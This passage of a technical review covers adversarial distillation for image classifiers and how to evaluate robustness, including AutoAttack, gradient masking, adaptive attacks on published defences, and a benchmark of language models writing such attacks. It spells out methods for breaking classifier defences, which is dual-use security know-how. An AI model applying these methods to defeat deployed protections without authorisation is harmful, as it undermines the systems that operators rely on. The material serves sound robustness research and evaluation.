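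### Confident teachers and adversarial variance

Teachers with few transferable images also tend to stay very confident when they classify the student's attacked images. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is zero for a completely certain prediction and log 10 ≈ 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely. A prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of 0.06. One of 45% for the likeliest class, with the rest spread evenly over nine others, has an entropy of 1.90.

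Soft labels from a nearly certain teacher are almost the same as the true labels, so the student loses most of the benefit of distillation and overfits much as it would under PGD-AT. Lee and Chung measured the resulting instability as adversarial variance, which is how much a student's predictions under attack depend on the particular images it trained on. They estimated it as follows:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves and distil a separate student on each half with the same teacher.
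2. Attack each student on the same test image and record its probabilities $\hat y$.
3. Take the geometric mean of the two predictions, class by class, and rescale it to sum to 1. Call the result $\bar y$.
4. Average $\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)$ over both students and all test images, then repeat the whole procedure with a second random split.

If the students give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the rescaled mean is (0.75, 0.25) and the variance is 0.11. The variance is one part of the expected loss under attack:

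$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big] = \text{noise} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar y)\big]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The noise term is zero if every image's label is certain. In the next table, variance rises with robust overfitting (the drop in PGD-20 accuracy by the last epoch).

| Teacher | Transferable images | Adversarial variance | Drop from best epoch |
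|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 98.1% | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| Rebuffi | 67.7% | 0.027 | 0.20 |
| Bartoldson | 19.9% | 0.083 | 5.44 |
| Gowal | 14.9% | 0.306 | 7.01 |

Splitting the data into more parts raised all the variances but never changed their order.

These four teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, so a further experiment is more informative. Lee and Chung kept the Rebuffi teacher and mixed a growing share of the true label into its soft labels. Adversarial variance and robust overfitting both rose steadily with that share. Since nothing else changed, the confidence of the labels must have caused both increases.

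### How SAAD weights the training images

Lee and Chung's method, SAAD (sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation), reduces the influence of images on which the teacher is overconfident. It multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked image:

$$L_{\text{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(t(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\, L_{\text{AD}}(x_i,\delta_i).$$

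Here $L_{\text{AD}}$ is the loss of another method, normally AdaAD with IGDM. An image gets a weight near zero when the teacher's prediction for it is certain. Discarding such images worked less well. With the Bartoldson teacher, training only on the 4,839 transferable images after a 90-epoch warm-up gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.42% for the full set.

Lee and Chung use entropy as a proxy for transferability because it doesn't require a separate attack on the teacher. They support this choice with a proof that the left side of the transferability condition exceeds the right by at least $H(t(x+\delta_S)) + \log m$, where m is the smallest probability that the teacher gives to any class under its own attack. They concede that this bound is not very informative for overconfident teachers, but it is never above zero for any teacher, since with C classes H is at most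 log C and m is at most 1/C. The case for using entropy is therefore empirical. With the Gowal teacher, a randomly chosen transferable image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time, so entropy is a useful but rough guide.

With that teacher and weight averaging for every method, SAAD scored 50.35% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.18% for IGDM and 46.12% for ARD. Changing the teacher helps at least as much as changing the method. ARD, one of the methods that need the least compute, reached 50.82% with the Chen teacher and no weight averaging. SAAD is therefore most useful to someone who can't choose the teacher, for example because the teacher is part of an existing system.

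### Images that small networks cannot learn robustly

The entropy results do not explain why confident labels are harmful even when they are correct. Lee and Chung (2026) trace the harm to a particular set of training images. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks: ten with PGD-AT, ten with TRADES and ten with ARD from each of four teachers. They used PGD-10 to attack all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images on each network, taken at its most robust epoch. They call an image robustly unlearnable for a design if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack.

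| Network | Wrong in all 60 | Right in all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images, so most of these images can't simply be mislabelled or unrecognisable. But the number of images that all 60 networks got right doesn't grow with size, so the advantage of large networks is less consistent than it appears from the first column. The paper prints the same two WideResNet-34-10 counts for CIFAR-100, so one pair may be a copying error, but the WideResNet-28-10 counts show the same trend.

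Lee and Chung tested what a ResNet-18 learns from its unlearnable images by shuffling the labels of those images and running PGD-AT. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on them, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images greatly reduced test accuracy. So late in training, the network memorises the unlearnable images and gains almost nothing from their labels.

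The memorisation also affects other images. Between the best and last epochs of PGD-AT, 10.2% of test images went from robust to non-robust. The final network still classified over 95% of these images correctly without an attack, but they were now closer to the decision boundary.

### A two-layer model of memorisation

Lee and Chung then proved that confident labels can cause this failure in a simplified setting with two classes. Each input has several patches. One patch carries a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. The signal lies along a direction u in learnable inputs and along a different direction v in unlearnable ones.

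The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay perpendicular to v, so it can't detect that signal. Both teachers are confident about the learnable inputs. On the unlearnable ones, the "good" teacher gives each class a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher detects v and is confident in the correct class, which makes it the better classifier.

The gradient of the loss shows why the better classifier is the worse teacher. Let f be the student's score for the correct class on an attacked input, σ(f) the resulting probability, and q the teacher's probability for that class. Then

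$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \sigma(f) - q.$$

On an unlearnable input, the student starts with a score near zero, so σ(f) is about 0.5. The good teacher has q = 0.5, which makes the gradient roughly zero, so the student learns almost nothing from the input. The bad teacher has q close to 1, so the gradient is about −0.5 and training keeps raising the student's score. The student can raise it only by memorising the random noise in that input. An attacker can later add a little of the memorised noise to a new input and outweigh the real signal.

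The theorems cover four cases, in all of which the student learns u.

| Training | Unlearnable inputs | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | near 0 |
| Adversarial training | a few | at least about 1/2 |
| Distillation, good teacher | a few | near 0 |
| Distillation, bad teacher | a few | at least about 1/2 |

All the test inputs are learnable, so an error of one half means that the student fails on inputs it could have learned to classify.

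The proofs require the patch dimension to be at least roughly the square of the number of training inputs. They also allow only a handful of unlearnable inputs and require an attack budget larger than the noise but smaller than the signal. The guarantee for the good teacher covers a limited training time, though this is longer than memorisation takes in the other cases. Lee and Chung saw the same contrast between the teachers in a simulation with 200 inputs and 100 dimensions, far fewer dimensions than the proofs require.

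The attacker can change only the signal patch during training but every patch at test time. This simplification may exaggerate the failures, because the student never trains against the kind of attack that defeats it. The good teacher's student has the same disadvantage but remains robust, so the contrast between the teachers still holds.

The Sehwag teacher is harder to explain with this theory. It is a ResNet-18, so it can't rely on features that a ResNet-18 student is unable to represent, yet it taught poorly. It is similarly hard to explain why self-distillation from a teacher's last epoch makes overfitting worse. Such teachers may be confident because they memorised the hard images or trained on more data. The general problem could therefore be confidence on the wrong images, and the student's lack of capacity could be only one way it arises.

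### The test with five distillation losses

Lee and Chung tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student and two teachers. The low-entropy teacher, a WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal, scores 66.10% under AutoAttack and has an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. The high-entropy teacher, a WideResNet-34-20 by Chen, scores 57.71% and has an entropy of 1.882. The table gives the students' AutoAttack accuracy at the last epoch.

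| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM with AdaAD | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

The worst result with the high-entropy teacher is 4.7 points above the best with the low-entropy one, so the teacher mattered more than the loss. But early stopping would have narrowed the gap between the PGD-20 averages, which is 12.5 points at the last epoch and 5.8 at each student's best epoch. Lee and Chung also used a low weight decay, 2 × 10⁻⁴, which makes overfitting start sooner. In a well-tuned baseline, a poor teacher would probably lower robust accuracy by less than ten points.

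The two teachers used with all five losses also differ in size and training, so the five results are not independent tests of entropy. Lee and Chung therefore compared 19 teachers and found a correlation above 0.9 between a teacher's uncertainty on hard images and its student's robustness. Fifteen of the 19 had already appeared in their earlier paper, so this is partly a reanalysis of the same models.

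Changing the perturbation budget is a different kind of test, because a smaller budget leaves fewer unlearnable images. The next table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students distilled from two teachers, the Chen WideResNet-34-10 (entropy 1.906) and the Gowal WideResNet-28-10 (entropy 0.198).

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Chen's student | Gowal's student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% | 0.7 |
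| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% | 6.6 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% | 11.0 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% | 13.6 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% | 12.8 |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when almost every image is learnable, as the theory predicts. But a smaller budget also makes training easier in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that the unlearnable images cause the whole gap.

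### Evidence from other groups

Other researchers have also linked hard images to overfitting in ordinary adversarial training. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack, then ran PGD training on 10,000 images at a time. The easiest 10,000 caused no robust overfitting, a random 10,000 caused some, and the hardest 10,000 made training fail. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so bad data may explain part of the unlearnable set after all. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of the true labels.

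*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a different group in Seoul, is the closest thing to an outside test of the remedy. They found that robust test accuracy began to fall just as the network started to fit its 10,000 hardest training images, while training accuracy on the easiest ones stayed flat. Robustness improved when they removed hard images partway through training, and also when they softened each image's label in proportion to its difficulty. An uncertain teacher softens labels in roughly the same way, but they did it without a teacher.

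Hard images can still be useful. Liu and colleagues found that adding progressively harder images improved robustness if they stopped training early. In the MART experiments, leaving misclassified images unattacked during training sharply reduced robustness. It seems best to keep these images in training without forcing the network to be certain about them.

### The entropy rule

Lee and Chung turn their result into a rule for choosing a teacher before any distillation. It replaces the 60 networks with one:

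1. Collect candidate teachers that are more robust than the student's architecture can become with PGD-AT or TRADES.
2. Train a network of the student's design with PGD-AT and keep its most robust checkpoint.
3. Attack every training image with PGD-10 against this network and keep the attacked images that it misclassifies.
4. Run each candidate teacher on those attacked images and compute the average entropy of its predictions.
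5. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

The rule adds little computation, because anyone comparing a new defence with established methods needs the PGD-AT network anyway, and each teacher needs only one pass over the selected images. A single network selects more images than the strict definition, which gives 5,217. All ten PGD-AT runs of the ResNet-18 missed the same 8,360 images, so any one of them would select at least that many. Using a TRADES network in step 2 worked about as well.

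Step 1 is essential, since a network that guesses at random has the highest entropy. Softening the labels of every image equally isn't enough either. When Zi and colleagues replaced the robust teacher in RSLAD with ordinary label smoothing, the student's AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 47.88% and fell to 43.92% by the end of training. With the robust teacher, it peaked at 51.49% and ended at 51.32%. Raising an overconfident teacher's softmax temperature would increase the entropy of its predictions without necessarily making it a better teacher.

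No other group appears to have tested the rule. Lee and Chung also found unlearnable images in CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they compared the 19 teachers only on CIFAR-10, and they have not tried ImageNet. Outside CIFAR-10, it is safer to use the rule to shortlist two or three teachers, distil a student from each, and choose the student with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.

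## Measuring robustness when the attacker knows the model

The AutoAttack scores used so far are good estimates for ordinary adversarially trained networks. A new defence needs more testing, because it may contain a component that AutoAttack handles badly. For example, the defence k-Winners-Take-All had a published robust accuracy of about 50% on CIFAR-10. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack and measured 18.50%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed an attack specifically for this defence and measured 0.16%.

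A full evaluation has four steps:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Run PGD with enough steps and restarts.
3. Run AutoAttack.
4. Write an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for this particular defence.

An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so each step can only lower the score.

### Fixing the threat model and running PGD

The attacks have to use the same norm and budget as the robustness claim. The original tests of k-Winners-Take-All included attacks that minimise the L2 size of the change, although the claim concerned L∞. Such attacks optimise the wrong quantity and make a model look stronger than it is. For a randomised defence, the threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows about the random numbers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* assumes the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn at test time.

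The same tests of k-Winners-Take-All ran for only 20 to 40 steps and without restarts. According to Tramèr and colleagues, restarts can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy still falls.

Running an attack for more steps doesn't make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, and extra steps then add little. They tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models. A step size of ε/4, the usual 2/255 on CIFAR, most often gave the lowest robust accuracy when combined with momentum.

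The choice of loss made a bigger difference. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the 43 models. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the true class's score. APGD and the DLR loss are parts of AutoAttack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

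Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered the average by more than four points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by one or two. A PGD test should therefore use at least two losses.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a researcher can't weaken it by accident. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, trying each one only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

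**APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or the best loss has not improved since the previous check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

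**Targeted APGD-DLR**, or APGD-T, uses the same procedure with a different loss. Cross-entropy fails on models with very large class scores because its gradient shrinks to zero, as it did for defensive distillation. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on are the class scores sorted from highest to lowest. If the true class scores 5 and the others 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 would leave the loss at −200/400 = −0.5, but would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

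The targeted version aims at one wrong class t at a time:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3+s_4)}.$$

AutoAttack runs the targeted DLR (difference of logits ratio) attack against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. The loss formula needs at least four classes, so it doesn't work for a two-class problem.

**FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves the input towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget.

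**Square Attack** needs only the model's scores. It changes a randomly chosen square of the image, keeps the change if the loss improves, and repeats this up to 5,000 times with squares that gradually shrink. Because it uses no gradients, it can succeed where the other three fail.

Croce and Hein ran each attack separately on 49 models. The table shows six of their CIFAR-10 results, each labelled with the name of the defence paper's first author. The Xiao model uses k-Winners-Take-All.

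| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry (PGD-AT) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Zhang (TRADES) | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Wang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
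| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same results on PGD-AT and TRADES. The cross-entropy attack fails on the Atzmon model because the model's scores are so large that almost every gradient is zero. FAB leaves the Xiao model at its clean accuracy of 79.28%, but Square works well against it. The Wang model's accuracy under all the attacks combined is about two points lower than under the best single attack, because different attacks fool it on different images.

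APGD-T was the most reliable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best one, whereas each of the others was at least 58 points behind on some model. AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, its score was 0.03 points above a published result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

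### Which parts matter

In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues added the four attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their attack success rate is the share of all test images for which the attacks find an adversarial example. It apparently includes images that the model misclassified before any attack, since the rates are close to 100% minus the published robust accuracy.

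| Network | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB | + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 (a vision transformer) | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Sparse ResNet-18 that masks its gradients | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

The first three networks are adversarially trained, and the two APGD attacks find nearly all the adversarial examples on them. On the WideResNet, FAB and Square take 78% of the computation and find no further examples. The two APGD attacks are therefore enough for routine checks during development, such as comparing several versions of PGD-AT. Square should stay in the final test because its 11-point gain on the last network exposes the masked gradients. FAB adds almost nothing on any of the four networks.

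### Recent papers that stop before AutoAttack

Papers from 2026 differ in which attacks they use to measure robustness. Lee and Chung, Pan and Yao, and Teymourian and colleagues all report AutoAttack scores. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study of small clothing-image networks, relies on PGD-20. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, report PGD and Carlini–Wagner results in their main tables, but no AutoAttack results. These papers are too few to show how common it is to leave out AutoAttack.

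In the last case, the omission barely affects the main claim. The proposed method aims to resist random noise, and it scores well below PGD-AT under PGD (32.53% against 45.80% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10). It matters more to anyone who takes the baselines from the same table:

| Method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.80% | 44.94% |
| TRADES | 48.78% | 45.91% |
| MART | 51.30% | 47.02% |

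MART leads PGD-AT by 5.5 points under PGD but by only 2.1 under the other attack. TRADES's lead over PGD-AT falls from 3.0 points to 1.0. If a new defence is tested only with PGD and beats PGD-AT by three points, most of that lead could disappear under a better attack.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking explains most of the large drops in accuracy under stronger attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three ways a defence's design can cause it. Operations such as rounding have no useful gradient. Randomness changes the gradient each time the attacker computes it. Very deep computation, such as a loop that cleans up the image before classification, can make gradients vanish or explode.

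The paper lists five warning signs:

- Single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones. A multi-step attack can take the same path and then continue, so it should never do worse.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 tries per image, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
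- A much larger budget hardly increases the attack's success.

The unlimited-budget test is an easy and convincing way to detect a failed attack. At ε = 0.5, with colour values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives the same answer for all of them, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can substitute any picture, so accuracy should be zero. If accuracy under PGD is above these limits, the attack has failed.

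In a recent example, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer classifier by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a class and receives a reward if it is right. Without adversarial training, it kept 55.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 250-step PGD attack, compared with 5.00% for an ordinary network. The attack had an L2 budget of 7.0, about four times the L2 size of changing every colour value by 8/255 (1.74), so 56% accuracy would be extraordinary if it were real.

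Under APGD-CE, the new network's lead over the ordinary one shrinks from 51 points to 1.3. In a separate test, the new network was 48.84% accurate on white-box PGD examples, which were crafted on the network itself, but only 8.29% accurate on black-box examples crafted on the ordinary network. Zou and colleagues rightly conclude that their training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

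They also combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training. This version scored 36.27% under APGD-CE, against 24.87% for adversarial training alone. It kept a similar lead after Square Attack, so masked gradients probably don't explain the whole gain. But they trained the reinforcement-learning networks for 2,000 epochs and the others for 100, so the baseline may be too weak.

A defence that shows none of the five signs may still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to use the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise.

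### Defences that later attacks broke

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9% and partly broke the seventh, which kept 55%. PGD-AT, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47%.

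In the same year, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached a similar result without using gradients. Their attack estimates the slope of the loss by testing two points on opposite sides of the current image:

$$g = \frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}\,v.$$

Here v is a random list of +1s and −1s, and h is a small number. The attack averages g over many choices of v. It measures how the loss changes over a finite distance, so it can still work where exact gradients are zero or misleading.

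| Defence | Original test | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | under 10% |
| PGD-AT (CIFAR-10) | 47% | just under 47% |
| Non-differentiable transformations (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% |
| Random transformations (ImageNet) | 36% | under 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% |

Four of these five defences are also among the nine in the other study, so the two studies cover ten distinct defences in total. Their agreement is still informative because their attacks work so differently.

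Almost no researchers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen published defences that used different strategies, and broke all thirteen with existing techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. The result shows that a claim to have run an adaptive attack gives little assurance without details. It doesn't prove that every defence of the period was weak, because the thirteen were not a random sample.

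### Building an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues describe how they found each attack, including what failed. Their approach comes down to four steps:

1. Read the defence's code and form a hypothesis about what stops PGD.
2. Attack the whole defence, including any processing of the image. If one component decides the outcome, concentrate on that.
3. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
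4. Start with plain gradient steps, and add complexity only when they fail.

For k-Winners-Take-All, they first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss jump up and down. The defence keeps the k largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the current plateau.

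They therefore took 100 steps, at each one averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps. This reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 0.16%. The attack takes about 2 million gradient computations per image, 100,000 times as many as PGD-20. Ordinary PGD-AT keeps more than 40% accuracy under strong attacks, so adding k-Winners-Take-All destroyed the robustness that adversarial training provides.

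Another of the thirteen defences, *The Odds are Odd*, flags an input as adversarial if its class scores change too much when the defence adds noise. Standard attacks are easy to spot in this way. PGD produces examples with unusually high confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the boundary that noise often changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead took a clean image from another class and used PGD to match its scores:

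$$\min_{x'} \;\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the clean image. The published detection rate was 71.4%. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected only 17% of its examples. When the attack also averaged over the noise, detection fell to zero. The defence's own authors had tried averaging over the noise, but with the ordinary PGD loss, which still produced suspiciously confident examples.

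### Randomised defences

Averaging over a defence's randomness is called expectation over transformation. If r stands for the random numbers, the attacker follows the gradient of the average loss:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big).$$

The random error in this estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so 100 samples give a tenth of the error of one sample. A tester should increase $n$ until robust accuracy stops falling.

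AutoAttack needs changes for randomized models. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and evaluated each Square Attack change by its average effect over 20 runs. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. All nine published scores they rechecked were too high, seven by more than 10 points, and one fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

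The measured robustness of a random model also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. One of the thirteen defences misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time by chance. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one error. Evaluators should therefore state whether they average robust accuracy over random draws or count an attack as successful if any of several tries causes an error.

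### Non-differentiable parts and the RobustBench rules

Some defences process the image before classifying it, for example by rounding its colours to a few levels. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD can't move. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced, solves this problem. If g is the processing step and f the classifier, the attack works as follows:

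1. Run the real defence, f(g(x)), and compute the loss.
2. On the way back, pretend that g leaves the image unchanged, and use the gradient of f at g(x) as the gradient for x.

This works because g(x) is close to x. For other operations, the attacker substitutes any smooth function with similar outputs. The attacker uses the substitute only in the second step, because using it in both steps means attacking a different model, which the paper found far less effective. BPDA usually needs more iterations than ordinary PGD because its gradients are approximate.

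RobustBench avoids most of these difficulties by restricting which models it accepts. Croce and colleagues, who run it, require a model to have generally nonzero gradients, to give the same output for the same input, and to contain no optimisation loop at test time. AutoAttack is usually reliable for models that meet these conditions. By 2022, the leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

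The RobustBench leaderboard gives each model's AutoAttack score and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from any attack. On the CIFAR-100 list, only four of the 38 entries have a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack score.

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Source of the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78% | 42.25% | APGD with BPDA |
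| WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues | 42.67% | 42.66% | MALT, a newer attack |
| MixedNUTS | 41.91% | 41.80% | its authors' adaptive AutoAttack |
| WideResNet-28-10 of Wang and colleagues | 38.83% | 38.77% | MALT |

MeanSparse adds an operation to the network in the second row that replaces signals close to their average with the average. The operation has a zero gradient for those signals, so it misleads AutoAttack much as rounding would. BPDA ignores the operation during the backward pass. MeanSparse seemed to add 2.1 points of robustness but ended 0.4 points below the network it modifies. It fell in the same way on CIFAR-10. The two networks trained in the usual way lost less than 0.1 points to a newer attack. AutoAttack is therefore a much safer final test for a new training method than for a component added to the network.

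### Whether language models can do this work

Adaptive attacks take experts time to write, which is one reason many defences are never tested against a good one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write these attacks. They found 211 defence papers with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

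The language model receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the clean images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most real defences, 11 of 51, but 13 of the 24 course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but fewer real defences.

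The researchers divided the work into four stages and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each one:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through it | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

The model failed on 20 defences before the attack began, often because the image-processing code was complicated. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow. When PGD failed after FGSM had worked, the cause was masked gradients, which the model never managed to fix. Giving it a published paper that attacked the same defence did not help much.

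These results date from early 2025, and language models have become far better at long programming tasks since then, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Even a perfect attacker might not break all 51 defences, because some may be robust. The PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is just above half its clean accuracy, so AutoAttack would not count as having broken it.

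Having a language model try to break a defence costs between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so researchers can afford to test their own defence this way before publishing. A working attack would disprove the claim of robustness. A failed attempt is little evidence of robustness unless the researchers check how far the model got, since it may never have run the defence correctly.

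## Standard and distilled models compared

PGD-AT, TRADES and adversarial distillation all produce an ordinary network with no added components, so AutoAttack compares them fairly. Lee and Chung made the broadest direct comparison in their paper on SAAD. They trained small networks with PGD-AT, TRADES, SAAD and six older distillation methods, and averaged most results over three runs. One of the six, AKD, trains the student on a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the true labels.

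### Scores on three datasets

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with two teachers. The strongest teacher is the leading RobustBench model. The Chen teacher here is the WideResNet-34-20, which is less robust but much better suited to distillation.

| Method | Clean, strongest teacher | AutoAttack, strongest teacher | Clean, Chen teacher | AutoAttack, Chen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
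| PGD-AT (no teacher) | 84.27% | 40.85% | – | – |
| TRADES (no teacher) | 82.70% | 46.46% | – | – |
| ARD | 84.63% | 41.66% | 85.57% | 48.78% |
| IAD | 84.43% | 41.80% | 84.64% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 84.28% | 44.42% | 84.12% | 50.58% |
| AKD | 84.62% | 41.79% | 84.51% | 49.03% |
| AdaAD | 85.07% | 44.55% | 85.10% | 52.43% |
| IGDM with AdaAD | 84.75% | 44.94% | 85.31% | 52.55% |
| SAAD | 84.27% | 50.34% | 85.78% | 52.69% |

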